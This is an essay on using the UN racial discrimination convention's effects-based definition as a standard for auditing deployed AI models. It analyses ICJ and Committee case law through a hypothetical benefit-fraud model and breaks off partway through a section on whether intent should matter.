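# Judging AI systems by discriminatory effect: the UN racial discrimination convention as a standard for auditing deployed models

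## The Convention, its supervisors and what an AI audit examines

The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965), known as ICERD or "the Convention", is a treaty under which states undertake to end racial discrimination in their own institutions and in public life. Under Article 1(1), a "distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference" is racial discrimination if it is "based on" one of five grounds (race, colour, descent, national origin or ethnic origin) and has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights. The word "effect" makes the treaty relevant to artificial intelligence, because a model that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claims can treat one ethnic group much worse than another without anyone having planned it. Such a model is hard to fault under a rule about intentions, but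 an examiner applying a rule about effects can start from what happened to the people it ranked or scored.

*Introduction* (Keane and Waughray, 2017), the opening chapter of a book on ICERD's first fifty years, traces the treaty to the "swastika epidemic", a worldwide outbreak of anti-Semitic incidents in the winter of 1959–60. A UN sub-commission responded with a resolution on racial and religious prejudice, and proposals for a binding instrument followed. In 1962 a General Assembly committee separated the work on race from the work on religion, largely because some states feared that a text on anti-Semitism would amount to legal recognition of Israel. The treaty on race took priority, and African and Asian states, many of them newly independent, pushed it through as a statement against apartheid and colonialism. The work on religion produced only a non-binding declaration, in 1981.

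During the drafting, delegates rejected a separate article on anti-Semitism. Most wanted a timeless text that singled out no particular form of racial discrimination, though they made an exception for apartheid. The resulting general wording is a major reason the 1965 treaty can be applied to software.

The General Assembly adopted the Convention on 21 December 1965 by 106 votes to none. Mexico abstained over the clause on reservations but later announced that it was in favour. The Convention entered into force on 4 January 1969. It had 182 parties on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

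### Who interprets the Convention, and with what force

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination ("the Committee") handles day-to-day supervision of the Convention. States parties elect its 18 experts for four-year terms, and the experts serve in a personal capacity rather than as delegates of their governments. Each state must report to the Committee on what it has done to carry out the treaty. The Committee questions the state's officials and then issues recommendations. Keane and Waughray recount that only five of the first 45 state reports acknowledged any racial discrimination, and two of those five attributed it to another state.

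The Committee also publishes general recommendations explaining how it interprets particular articles. These matter most for an audit because they contain much of the detail that the treaty text lacks. In *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*, an introductory note for the UN's legal library, McDougall writes that lawyers consider them authoritative interpretations. They are not binding, however. The Convention gives the Committee power to make "suggestions and general recommendations", and a state that disregards them faces criticism at its next review but no penalty.

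A person who has suffered discrimination can complain to the Committee only against a state that has accepted such complaints by making a declaration under Article 14, and only after trying the available domestic remedies. States are still making these declarations. Colombia did so in July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*.

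The Committee is in no position to inspect models. It lost more than 30 per cent of its meeting time in 2025 because of the UN's cash shortage, and when it met in April 2026 it had no confirmation of a second session that year, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Opens One Hundred and Seventeenth*. A UN human rights official told the same meeting that algorithms were increasingly fuelling racial discrimination.

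The International Court of Justice has firmer powers but rarely uses them. Under Article 22, a state can take another state to the Court over the interpretation or application of the Convention if negotiation and the treaty's own procedures have failed to settle the matter. The judgment binds both states. Ukraine brought such a case against Russia over the treatment of Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 January 2024* (2024) explains that the Court could rule only on alleged breaches of the two treaties that Ukraine relied on. The Court found that Russia had breached Articles 2(1)(a) and 5(e)(v) of the Convention through the school system it introduced in Crimea, and rejected Ukraine's other claims under the Convention by ten votes to five, as the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *UN Court finds Russia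 violated international law, yet ignores MH17* reported.

Auditors need to know that the International Court of Justice and the Committee do not always agree. Qatar complained to both about measures that the United Arab Emirates had taken against Qatari citizens. The Committee had maintained since 2004 that unequal treatment by citizenship can be discrimination if it lacks a legitimate aim or is out of proportion to that aim, and in 2019 it accepted Qatar's complaint on that basis. The Court considered the Committee's position but disagreed in *Application of the CERD* (2021), holding that "national origin" does not include a person's current nationality. (CERD is the Court's abbreviation for the Convention; other writers use it for the Committee.) The Court recalled an earlier judgment, about a different treaty, in which it had described itself as "in no way obliged" to adopt a supervisory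 committee's interpretation. An audit can therefore reasonably rely on the Committee's general recommendations, but the Court could reject some of the interpretations in them.

A third source of guidance is the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who visits countries and reports each year to the UN Human Rights Council. The Rapporteur's findings are not binding, but they contain the UN's most direct discussion of ICERD and AI. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, Ashwini K.P. (2024) criticised the widespread assumption that technology is neutral, applied the Convention article by article to AI systems, and recommended specific checks to states and companies.

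### How a treaty between states reaches a company

Suppose a city buys a model from the private company that built it and uses it to screen benefit claims for fraud. The city suspends payment to anyone the model flags. Of the city's 100,000 claimants, 80,000 belong to group A, the majority, and 20,000 to group B, an ethnic minority. No one at the city intends to harm group B.

The suspended payments bring the case under Article 5 of the Convention, which requires states to guarantee equality before the law in the enjoyment of a long list of rights, including social security (Article 5(e)(iv)). The list also includes work, housing, education and medical care, so models that screen job applicants or prospective tenants raise the same kind of question. As McDougall points out, the drafters introduced the list with the word "notably", which leaves room for rights they did not name.

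Under Article 2(1)(a), each state undertakes to engage in no racial discrimination and to ensure that its public authorities, "national and local", do the same. This covers the city, which is a local authority. Suspending a payment is the city's own act, even when purchased software prompts it, and if that act is discriminatory, the national state is responsible for it under international law.

Article 2(1)(c) adds a duty close to auditing. States must review their policies, including local ones, and amend or annul laws and regulations that "have the effect of creating or perpetuating racial discrimination". A fraud model is neither a law nor a regulation, so a lawyer would have to argue that it forms part of the local policy under review. That reading seems fair, since the model determines whose payments stop, but the text does not settle it.

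The company is harder to hold to the Convention because it is not a party to the treaty, and no one can bring it before the Committee or the Court. Article 2(1)(d) instead requires each state to "prohibit and bring to an end" racial discrimination by "any persons, group or organization", through legislation where circumstances require it. The treaty's obligations therefore reach the company only through the state's domestic law. If a country's courts do not apply treaties directly and its parliament has outlawed only deliberate discrimination, a company whose model unintentionally harms group B may have broken no rule that a local judge can enforce, even though the state may be in breach of the Convention for failing to prohibit such harm.

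Companies cannot claim the Convention's protection as victims. Qatar's case included a complaint about blocked media corporations, and the International Court of Justice dismissed that part because the Convention "concerns only individuals or groups of individuals". An audit under the Convention therefore has to measure effects on people. If a bank's model scored small businesses for credit, the auditor would have to examine how the scores affected the businesses' owners and workers.

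Remedies follow the same domestic path. Under Article 6, states must give everyone within their jurisdiction effective protection through national tribunals and other institutions, along with the right to seek "just and adequate reparation or satisfaction" for damage. A claimant from group B whose rent money stopped would go first to a local appeal body or court, and would reach the UN committee in Geneva much later, if at all. Ashwini K.P. warns that AI makes the first step harder. Officials often leave evidence of how they reached a decision, but an automated system may leave no comparable evidence, and contract and intellectual property law can keep outsiders from examining a commercial model.

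Alongside the treaty, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. Under them, a company has a responsibility to prevent, mitigate and remedy human rights harms that it causes or contributes to, and to carry out due diligence, meaning an organised effort to find such harms in its own business. The word "responsibility" was chosen deliberately, because the Principles are not law and no claimant can sue under them. In the example, they apply to the company that built the fraud model whether or not the country has a suitable statute, but the company risks only its reputation and its contracts by ignoring them. Ashwini K.P. accepts that voluntary standards can give useful practical guidance but argues that regulation should not rest on them alone. She asks states to make due diligence on AI a legal duty, with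 explicit criteria for racial and ethnic bias.

### What an audit looks at

An audit is a structured examination of a system's outputs and consequences against a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because two competent auditors with different standards can reach opposite conclusions about bias from the same records. Here the standard is the Convention's definition of racial discrimination. The auditor's findings are evidence, not a legal ruling, and a court, a regulator or the city's council may act on them or ignore them.

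An AI audit examines a deployed model, meaning one that an organisation already uses to make or inform decisions about people. In the example, the company is the developer because it built the system, and the city is the deployer because it uses the system to decide about claimants. An auditor needs information from both, since the developer knows the training data and the design, while the deployer knows whose payments stopped, for how long, and who won an appeal.

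A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Under the Convention, the protected attributes are race, colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin. On the Court's reading, citizenship is not one of them, but it may well be a proxy, meaning an input that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one. Postcodes and surnames are often proxies, and inputs that look purely financial can be too. Ashwini K.P. cites research that found a strong correlation between credit scores and race, so a lender that relies on credit scores may disadvantage particular groups even if it does not use race as an input.

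Organisations often test a model before release, which is different from auditing its outcomes, though the two are easily confused. In the example, the developer would run the model on old claims, for which the city already knows or believes it knows who committed fraud, and compare the results for the two groups. This is worth doing because it can stop a bad model before anyone loses money, which no later audit can do. Ashwini K.P. recommends completing due diligence, with data-testing protocols and thresholds, before deployment, and then monitoring the system continuously, including through regular audits of impact.

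The test covers only the model, but the Convention's definition concerns the enjoyment of rights. Whether a flag impairs someone's right to social security depends on what the city does next. The same wrong flag could lead to a phone call that clears the claimant within two days, or to a letter in a language the claimant reads poorly, a missed deadline and three months without income. The deployer can also change the threshold for a flag after purchase, or use the model on claimants unlike those in the old data.

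Two education cases in Ashwini K.P.'s report show how much of the harm can come from the way a system is used. In the Netherlands, students of African descent reportedly had to shine lights in their faces before the software controlling access to important examinations would recognise them. A laboratory test could have measured how often the software failed on darker skin, but it would not have shown what students had to do to sit the examination. In the United Kingdom in 2020, a regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted A-level grades by each school's past results. It lowered the scores of 40 per cent of students, many of them at schools in poorer areas, and raised a disproportionately high number at fee-paying schools. The government reversed the adjustment after a public outcry, but by then university admissions were already in disarray. The disparity was by income and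 type of school, so this case is not an example of racial discrimination, but it does show the harm that can follow when an effect is discovered only after decisions have been issued.

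## What "purpose or effect" means in the Convention's definition

A disparity in a model's decisions is racial discrimination under the Convention only if it meets every element of the definition in Article 1(1). In the International Court of Justice's *Application of the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (2024), the full judgment in Ukraine's case over Crimea, Ukraine counted three elements and Russia four. The Court settled on two: a difference in treatment "based on" a listed ground, and a "purpose or effect" of impairing equal rights.

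The second element contains an effects test, meaning that effects alone can be enough to establish discrimination. The judgment was the Court's first on whether a state had broken the Convention, so it is the natural place to see how much that test matters in practice.

### The words of Article 1(1)

The definition begins with the act, a "distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference". If the city in the benefits example stopped payments to everyone in group B, it would clearly be drawing a distinction. Its fraud model is a harder case, because it applies the same formula and threshold to all 100,000 claimants. The Court held that discrimination can result from a measure that is "neutral on its face", rejecting Russia's argument that equal treatment of this kind can never be racial discrimination. *Separate Opinion of Judge Iwasawa*, by one of the 15 judges, explains that a rule that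 looks equal can still do unjustifiable and disproportionate harm to a protected group.

In the case, Russia and Ukraine disagreed mainly about the words "based on". Russia said that a measure had to have "directly targeted or singled out" the two communities. Ukraine replied that it need only "directly implicate" a group, and cited the Committee's view that "based on" means the same as "on the grounds of". The Court took a position between the two, holding that a neutral measure falls within the definition if its "effects show that it is 'based on' a prohibited ground". Under this wording, the effect is evidence of a link with race or ethnicity, and a gap between two groups is not enough if it has another cause.

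In the 2021 Qatar case, the Court held that the listed grounds do not include current nationality. It read all of them as things a person has from birth, and took "origin" to mean a person's "bond to a national or ethnic group at birth". In 2024 the Court relied on the same reading to exclude political opinion, which had large consequences for Ukraine.

Purpose and effect are alternatives, and neither state disputed this. But Russia insisted that a disparity counts only if it results from an act of differential treatment on racial grounds, which would make the word "effect" largely redundant.

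The effect must consist of "nullifying or impairing" the recognition, enjoyment or exercise of human rights. Russia took this to require the actual violation of a right that already exists in international law. The International Court of Justice's reasoning on schooling suggests a less demanding test. The Court held that even if the Convention gives no general right to schooling in a minority language, changes to such schooling could discriminate in the enjoyment of the right to education. By the same reasoning, it should be enough that the city's method of checking claims makes social security harder for group B to enjoy than for others, even if group B has no right to any particular method.

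The words "on an equal footing" require a comparison, as Iwasawa notes, and the Court sometimes required the people compared to be closely alike. When Ukraine complained about measures against Crimean Tatar leaders who opposed Russian control, the Court objected that Ukraine had not shown that these leaders were worse affected than other people "engaged in similar conduct". For the fraud model, that could mean comparing group B claimants only with group A claimants whose files look similar. This may be fairer, but it may also hide what disadvantages group B.

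The definition covers only the "political, economic, social, cultural or any other field of public life", which clearly includes public benefits.

### Citizenship and special measures

Article 1(2) excludes distinctions "between citizens and non-citizens" from the Convention, and Article 1(3) does the same for laws on nationality, citizenship and naturalisation. A city that paid a benefit only to citizens would therefore not be in breach for that reason alone. In 2024, however, the Court added that these clauses do not protect an application of citizenship law that discriminates by national or ethnic origin in purpose or effect.

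The qualification did not help Ukraine. After 2014, residents of Crimea had to choose between taking Russian citizenship and keeping Ukrainian citizenship with fewer civil and political rights. Ukraine argued that this choice fell hardest on Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians. The Court answered that the consequences depended on whether a person was a citizen or a foreigner, and that the rules applied to everyone under Russian jurisdiction regardless of ethnicity. The fact that the rules might affect a significant number of people from the two groups did not make the rules racial discrimination. If the city's fraud model used citizenship as an input, an auditor could not establish racial discrimination just by showing that many non-citizens belong to group B.

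Article 1(4) protects special measures, often called affirmative action, which are temporary steps taken solely to secure the adequate advancement of certain racial or ethnic groups or individuals. If the city paid for extra caseworkers to help group B claimants complete their forms, a claimant from group A would have a weak complaint. A more lenient fraud threshold for group B would be much more contentious. The city would have to show that the threshold was temporary and served only that purpose, and Iwasawa would subject any other open use of ethnicity to the most rigorous scrutiny.

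### How the Committee reads the definition

To decide whether an action has an effect contrary to the Convention, the Committee looks for an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on a group distinguished by one of the listed grounds (General Recommendation 14, 1993). A disparity alone is therefore not enough to establish discrimination, since the state can still defend the measure that caused it. The Committee accepts a difference in treatment if its criteria are legitimate when judged against the Convention's objectives and purposes, or if it qualifies as a special measure.

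Iwasawa finds this formula too lenient on open distinctions by race, because it seems to let a state justify them merely by showing that its criteria are legitimate. Iwasawa would call such distinctions "inherently suspect" and put a very heavy burden on the state to justify them. This criticism is stronger for a model that takes ethnicity as an input than for one that does not, where the Committee's word "unjustifiable" already implies that a defence is needed.

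General Recommendation 32 (2009), which is mainly about special measures, clarifies part of what the earlier text left vague. The Committee states there that discrimination under the Convention includes both intentional discrimination and discrimination in effect. It adds that a state can discriminate by treating people the same when their situations are "objectively different". Suppose the city gives every flagged claimant ten days to answer a letter written in the majority language. A claimant who has to find a translator first has less time to reply. *Separate Opinion of Judge Charlesworth* cites the same recommendation for the idea that a measure with such effects must have a legitimate aim and be proportional to it.

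The Committee also dealt with proof in two individual complaints against Slovakia. In *L.R. v. Slovakia* (2005), which Iwasawa quotes, it said that the definition covers measures that are not discriminatory at face value but are so "in fact and effect". It added that this indirect discrimination "can only be demonstrated circumstantially", so the context of each complaint needs full attention. In *V.S. v. Slovakia* (2016) it went further and said that demanding proof of discriminatory intent is inconsistent with a ban on discriminatory effects. By this reasoning, a developer's emails about group B would be useful evidence in an audit, but the audit could still find discrimination without them.

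### The Court's test

The International Court of Justice avoided the term "indirect discrimination" but set out a test for it in one paragraph of the 2024 judgment. If the purpose of a measure is to treat people differently on a listed ground, it is racial discrimination without further inquiry. If its stated purpose is unrelated to those grounds, the fact that officials apply it to people of a certain ethnicity does not by itself prove discrimination.

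An apparently neutral measure can still be discriminatory if there is "convincing evidence" that it produces a "disparate adverse effect", the Court's term for harm to rights that falls more heavily on one racial or ethnic group. In the example, the auditor would have to show both that the model flags group B more often or less accurately and that the flags harm its members' enjoyment of social security.

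Under the Court's exception, a disparate adverse effect is not racial discrimination if it "can be explained in a way that does not relate to the prohibited grounds". The Court did not say in that paragraph whether the explanation must be a good reason for causing the harm. It closed with a warning, taken from the Qatar judgment, that "mere collateral or secondary effects" on a protected group do not by themselves amount to racial discrimination.

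Russia wanted the Court to require statistical proof, and Ukraine said no such requirement existed. The Court accepted "reliable and significant" statistical evidence, but also any other reliable method. The party alleging a fact normally has to prove it, but a party that cannot reach the evidence may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The party that holds the evidence has a duty to co-operate in producing it. An outside auditor without access to a vendor's model is in a similar position to Ukraine, which had no access to Crimea. This is only an analogy, because the rules govern disputes between states.

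The Court also required Ukraine to prove a pattern, meaning a significant number of connected discriminatory acts, because Ukraine had complained of a campaign rather than separate incidents. Charlesworth was concerned that readers would mistake this for a general rule, and pointed out that a single act against a single victim breaches the Convention. Charlesworth added that one measure can be a pattern on its own if it affects an indefinite number of people. A model that scores every claimant in a city is such a measure.

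### What happened to Ukraine's claims

The Court examined eight types of measure. It found a disparate adverse effect in four places, and in three of those it accepted an explanation that defeated the claim.

| Measure | Disparate adverse effect? | Explanation unrelated to ethnicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, abductions and torture | Left open | Victims' political opposition | Failed |
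| Searches, detentions and prosecutions of Crimean Tatars | Yes | Religious or political affiliation | Failed |
| Ban on the Mejlis | Yes | Political activities of some leaders | Failed |
| Citizenship rules | Not enough to show ethnic differentiation | Legal status as citizen or foreigner | Failed |
| Limits on cultural gatherings | Yes | Russia's general restrictiveness | Failed |
| Limits on media outlets | Some support in reports, no firm finding | Similar closures elsewhere in Russia | Failed |
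| Damage to cultural heritage | Not proved | Various, accepted as plausible | Failed |
| Schooling in Ukrainian | Yes | None that accounted for the fall | Succeeded |
| Schooling in Crimean Tatar | Not proved | Not needed | Failed |

The claim about violence rested on 13 incidents involving named victims and on reports by international organisations. The UN human rights office had counted at least 42 victims of enforced disappearance between March 2014 and June 2018. Ukraine said that nine out of ten people still missing were Crimean Tatar or ethnic Ukrainian. Russia counted all missing persons in Crimea, not only those still missing, and cited its own prosecutors' figures to say that almost 80 per cent were ethnic Russians. The Court did not choose between the figures. Relying on the same UN reports, it found that attackers had chosen people for their opposition to Russian control. It noted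 that people of Russian and Central Asian origin had also suffered violence, and concluded that political opposition explained any disparity.

The evidence on police raids was stronger. Several UN bodies had reported that Russian forces raided Crimean Tatar homes, businesses and meeting places disproportionately often, and the Court accepted this as proof of a disparate adverse effect. Russia said the measures were meant to fight extremism and terrorism, and it justified some searches by citing public health concerns about spoilt food. The Court thought some of these stated purposes looked like a "pretext" for targeting people because of their religious or political affiliation. But it rejected the claim because Ukraine had not presented convincing evidence that Russia targeted them because of their ethnicity.

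In the same part of the judgment, the Court said that law enforcement measures are "unjustifiable" if officials apply them solely on the assumption that people's ethnic origin makes them prone to certain crimes. A predictive model that treated membership of group B as a sign of fraud would come very close to applying this assumption. Suspending a benefit is not ordinarily law enforcement, but it is hard to see why the assumption would be more acceptable in a benefits office.

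The Mejlis was the executive body of the Qurultay, an assembly that Crimean Tatars elect directly. Since every member of the Mejlis was a Crimean Tatar, the Court found that the ban "by its very nature" had a disparate adverse effect. It then found that Russia had banned the Mejlis because of the political activities of some of its leaders. Ukraine had weakened its own case by stating in its written pleadings that the real reason for the ban was the Crimean Tatars' opposition to Russian aggression.

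The Court relied on comparisons to decide two of the lesser claims. Russian authorities had restricted celebrations of Ukrainian Flag Day and Taras Shevchenko's birthday, but they had also refused events by ethnic Russians and allowed some by the two minorities. Russia likewise compared media closures in Crimea with closures in the rest of its territory, and the Court took this as a sign that ethnicity was not the reason. An explanation supported by such a comparison is much more persuasive than a stated motive because others can check it.

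The schooling claim succeeded on statistical evidence. The number of children in Crimea taught in Ukrainian fell from 12,694 in 2013–14, the last school year before the Russian takeover, to 2,154 a year later, 949 the year after that, and 371 in 2016–17. Over the same period, Ukrainian schools fell from seven to one and classes from 875 to 28. There was no such decline in teaching in other languages, including Crimean Tatar. The Court held that such a sudden and steep fall had a disparate adverse effect on ethnic Ukrainian children and their parents.

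Russia said the fall happened because families had less use for Ukrainian and many ethnic Ukrainians had left. The UN human rights office considered departures and a dominant Russian cultural environment to be the main reasons. The Court accepted that these causes were real but did not believe they could explain a drop of more than 90 per cent in genuine demand. An explanation therefore has to account for the full size of the disparity. If the city could show that differences in income accounted for a third of the gap between groups A and B, it would still have to explain the other two thirds.

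The Court reached its conclusion without finding ill will towards the pupils. Ukraine's witnesses described harassment of parents, Russia's witnesses denied it, and the Court could not establish that it had happened. The Court faulted Russia, which had full control of the public schools, for not showing that it had taken steps to relieve the pressure its own reorganisation had put on parents. Similarly, if a deployer has full control of its model and does nothing about a disparity that appears after the model goes into use, the lack of hostile motive may not be a sufficient defence.

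Thirteen judges voted for the finding on schooling, and two, Yusuf and Tuzmukhamedov, voted against it. Five voted against rejecting the remaining claims: President Donoghue and Judges Sebutinde, Bhandari, Charlesworth and Pocar. Pocar and Tuzmukhamedov were judges ad hoc, whom the parties had appointed for this case alone.

The Court also ruled that Article 6 requires a state to investigate when there are reasonable grounds to suspect racial discrimination, and that ignoring those grounds can be a breach even if the suspicion later proves unfounded. A city that ignored an audit showing a large unexplained gap could expose its national government to such a claim. The standard is demanding, though. Although the Court accepted that the police raids disproportionately affected Crimean Tatars, it held that Ukraine had failed to show reasonable grounds for suspicion at the time.

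### The judges' disagreement over the exception

Three separate opinions interpret the exception for effects with an unrelated explanation differently. Charlesworth treats explanation and justification as the same requirement. Once a disparate adverse effect is proved, the burden normally passes to the state to show that the measure has a legitimate aim and is proportional to it. The explanation counts as unrelated to the listed grounds only if the state shows both.

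By that standard, Charlesworth found that the Court had examined Russia's account of the schools closely but accepted its accounts of the raids and the Mejlis ban too readily. On the ban, the Court even passed the burden back to Ukraine by asking for convincing evidence that Russia had acted on ethnic grounds. Charlesworth also objected to the assumption that political and ethnic reasons exclude each other, because almost all actions have several motives and police may guess a Crimean Tatar's politics from their ethnicity.

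That objection seems right to me about the raids, where the Court itself had identified a pretext. It is weaker on the ban, given what Ukraine had conceded.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Pocar*, Pocar argues that the phrase about explaining an effect without reference to the listed grounds is ambiguous and seems to suggest that discrimination must always involve intent, open or concealed. A state acting in complete good faith can produce a disparate adverse effect, and Pocar would then require it to prove a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The concern is serious for automated decisions because a city can nearly always say truthfully that its model is designed to detect fraud, not ethnicity. If that were a complete explanation, the effects test would cover almost no cases.

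Iwasawa, who voted with the majority on every claim under the Convention, is less troubled by the same phrase. Iwasawa thinks it matches the concept of indirect discrimination that human rights courts and committees already use, under which a state needs a legitimate reason that does not involve a listed ground. Iwasawa calls the sentence about "mere collateral or secondary effects" "wholly unnecessary", since such effects already have an explanation unrelated to those grounds. Similarly, when a developer describes a disparity as a side effect, the description doesn't help an auditor until someone has found the cause of the disparity.

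Charlesworth's and Iwasawa's readings would bring the Court close to the Committee's position, but the Court's 2024 judgment is harder to reconcile with them. In rejecting the claim about the Mejlis, the Court considered why Russia had imposed the ban but not whether a ban was a proportionate response. It came closest to weighing burdens in the schooling claim, where it referred to changes that make it "unreasonably difficult" for families to avoid disruption to their children's education.

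### Whether politics can be separated from ethnicity

The exception damaged Ukraine's case so much because the Court treated political opinion and ethnic origin as separate. Atrey (2024), in *Ukraine v Russian Federation*, argues that this was a conceptual mistake. Being a minority is partly a political condition, so a minority's opposition to the government may be closely connected to its ethnic identity. Atrey traces the error to the Qatar judgment and its idea that the listed grounds are fixed at birth. In support, Atrey quotes the separate opinion of Donoghue, who wrote that governments can create or strengthen an ethnic identity by how they treat a group, and who called the view of ethnicity as objective and fixed at birth an "oversimplification".

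*Separate Opinion, Partly Concurring and Partly Dissenting, of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* defends separating political views from ethnic origin. Tuzmukhamedov argues that if opposition to Russia were part of being a Crimean Tatar, then Crimean Tatars who supported joining Russia would not be "real" ones. This is a fair objection to including political views in the definition of an ethnic group, but it does not answer Charlesworth and Pocar's narrower point that officials may presume a person's politics from their ethnicity. Someone the police search on that presumption has suffered because of their ethnic origin, whatever they believe.

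Atrey also finds the judgment inconsistent. The Court called language "an essential social bond" among members of an ethnic group and so connected Ukrainian-language schooling with ethnicity, but it saw no such connection between politics and ethnicity. The inconsistency is real, but the evidence also differed. On schooling, the Court had yearly figures, a comparison with other languages, and an explanation that clearly did not account for the full change in the figures.

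Tuzmukhamedov would have rejected the schooling claim too, arguing that parents had switched to Russian voluntarily and that most ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea had preferred Russian-language schools even before 2014. That earlier preference helps explain why there were only 12,694 pupils to begin with, but not why the number fell by 83 per cent in one year.

When the definition is applied to a model, the dispute is about which inputs count as unrelated to ethnicity. The Court did not consider political affiliation close enough to ethnic origin, though language may be. The judges had no occasion to consider proxies such as a postcode or a surname.

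### Explanation and justification

Explaining a disparity means showing that it has a source unrelated to race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, while justifying it means showing that the measure behind it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The two tests can lead to different results, as the Mejlis ban shows. The Court ended its analysis once it had found a political reason for the ban. Pocar would have found a breach even assuming that the reason was exclusively political, because Russia had not shown why it needed to dissolve the whole body when it could have acted against the three members it accused of organising a blockade of Crimea.

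The fraud model can produce the same split. Suppose it flags group B more often than group A, and the entire gap comes from one input, the number of times a claimant's reported income changed during the year. Irregular work is more common in group B. The model flags group A claimants with equally irregular incomes just as often, and nothing suggests that ethnicity influenced the choice of input. On the Court's wording, the city has a good argument that the effect has an explanation unrelated to ethnic origin.

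The city could still fail to justify what it does. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the city stops all payments as soon as the model flags a file, before anyone has looked at it. If requesting payslips while payments continued would catch nearly as much fraud, suspension is out of proportion to the aim. The Committee could then find the impact unjustifiable, even though the Court might regard it as explained on the same facts.

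The answers can also be reversed. Suppose the city sends every claim written in group B's language to a caseworker who can read it, which delays payment by several days. If, as the Court said of Crimea, language is a bond that holds an ethnic group together, the delay has an obvious connection with ethnic origin, and an explanation unrelated to ethnicity would be hard to find. The delay might still be easy to justify, since the city has to understand a claim before it can pay it, and a short wait may be the least burdensome way to avoid mistakes. It would be harder to justify if the city could afford a second caseworker and chose not to hire one.

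## Arguments for and against ignoring intent when a model discriminates

The Convention's definition lets an auditor find racial discrimination without proving that anyone intended it. Whether that is a sensible rule for AI systems is a separate matter, on which lawyers and philosophers disagree. The case for the rule has three premises:

1. The intentions of the people who build and use a model seldom determine which group it disfavours.
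2. People harmed by an opaque model can rarely obtain evidence of anyone's intent.
3. The Convention aims at equal enjoyment of rights, and unintended harm defeats that aim just as intended harm does.

If all three premises are true, an audit that required proof of intent would miss much of the harm that the Convention exists to prevent. The premise about equal enjoyment matters most, because someone who thinks that only ill will makes discrimination wrong could accept the other two and conclude that AI systems seldom discriminate. The argument supports dropping intent as a requirement, but it gives no reason to disregard a discriminatory purpose when an auditor finds one.

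### Whether intentions decide whom a model disfavours

*Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020), a report by the then UN Special Rapporteur on racism, describes how systems can discriminate without racist intent. Relevant criteria can act as proxies for race, and a company can sell a discriminatory product because it cares only about profit. Achiume also cites research on officials who automated decisions to make them fairer but produced systems that punished poor people. Achiume's successor, Ashwini K.P., adds that a designer's choice of variables and thresholds can introduce bias even when the data represent the population perfectly.

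The choice of what to predict can have the same result. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives the example of a hospital that decides which patients should get extra care by predicting their future health costs. The hospital then puts patients who are likely to use more healthcare, and who are disproportionately white, ahead of others who are equally sick, even if nobody there intends it.

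But choosing a target or an input is a deliberate act, and someone can do it for a racist reason. In the practice called redlining, American businesses denied services to neighbourhoods they considered risky because of the residents' race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) notes that "proxy discrimination" in the United States originally meant this kind of intentional substitution. Achiume describes more recent reports that China has used facial recognition to look exclusively for Uighurs and record their movements. A developer hostile to group B could likewise add postcodes to the fraud model and call them a financial indicator.

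These examples are exceptions to the premise, which the word "seldom" allows for. They only weakly support an intent requirement, because redlining produces a large disparity that an auditor can find without knowing what the lender was thinking. A harder case is a developer who picks an input innocently, learns from a test that it disproportionately harms group B, and keeps it. Lawyers could argue at length about whether keeping it counts as intent. An auditor applying an effects test doesn't need to resolve that question, though a court deciding on a penalty would want to.

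### Whether claimants could prove intent

Courts usually work out what people intended by questioning them and reading their emails and memos. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these methods fail when even a model's makers cannot tell how it reaches its decisions. A court can infer little about their intent from decisions they may not have foreseen.

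Bathaee imagines a judge who relies on a model trained on past sentencing decisions. If those decisions were racially biased and postcodes correlate with race, the model may give postcodes far too much weight. A defendant could show that the model's recommendations repeatedly disadvantaged one race. But under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court requires evidence of discriminatory intent in this kind of constitutional challenge, and the judge has no such intent. In Bathaee's view, the intent test leaves the model's user "functionally" immune. Many such claims would also fail before an expert could examine the model.

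Ashwini K.P. points out that some systems keep updating themselves after release and can come to rely on factors that nobody programmed them to use. Achiume is more concerned that the people affected face a steep burden of proof, while companies have few legal duties to show that their systems do not discriminate.

One argument against ignoring intent is that courts have never needed direct access to a person's thoughts to find it. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law is a tool for assigning blame and managing risk, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. Courts could do the same for conduct involving AI. Bathaee would also keep intent, but proposes a sliding scale. Existing intent tests would largely continue to apply where people make the decision with a model's help. Where a model acts on its own, liability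 would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users set, and how carefully they monitored it.

Opacity also varies from model to model. Weerts and colleagues explain that the coefficient on an input in a simple linear model shows how strongly that input affects the prediction. With a complex model, an examiner can change the input and see whether the prediction changes.

Neither point justifies the intent requirement. A court that imputes intent whenever a city keeps a model after learning of a disparity is applying something close to an effects test. Inspecting a model can show how it produces a score, but not why someone built it that way. Bathaee notes that even if postcode ranked above other inputs, that would not prove discriminatory intent, because a court could read postcode as a sign of poverty.

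Evidence of effects can also be hard to get. An auditor comparing two groups needs a way to tell who belongs to each, and Achiume reports that some European Union countries prohibit collecting such data. The difficulty of proving intent is a good reason not to require it, but claimants may still struggle to prove a disparity.

### Equal enjoyment without blame

Ashwini K.P. considers intent "irrelevant" to a state's duty to act when an AI system discriminates. Achiume agrees, because the Convention aims at more than applying the same rules to everyone.

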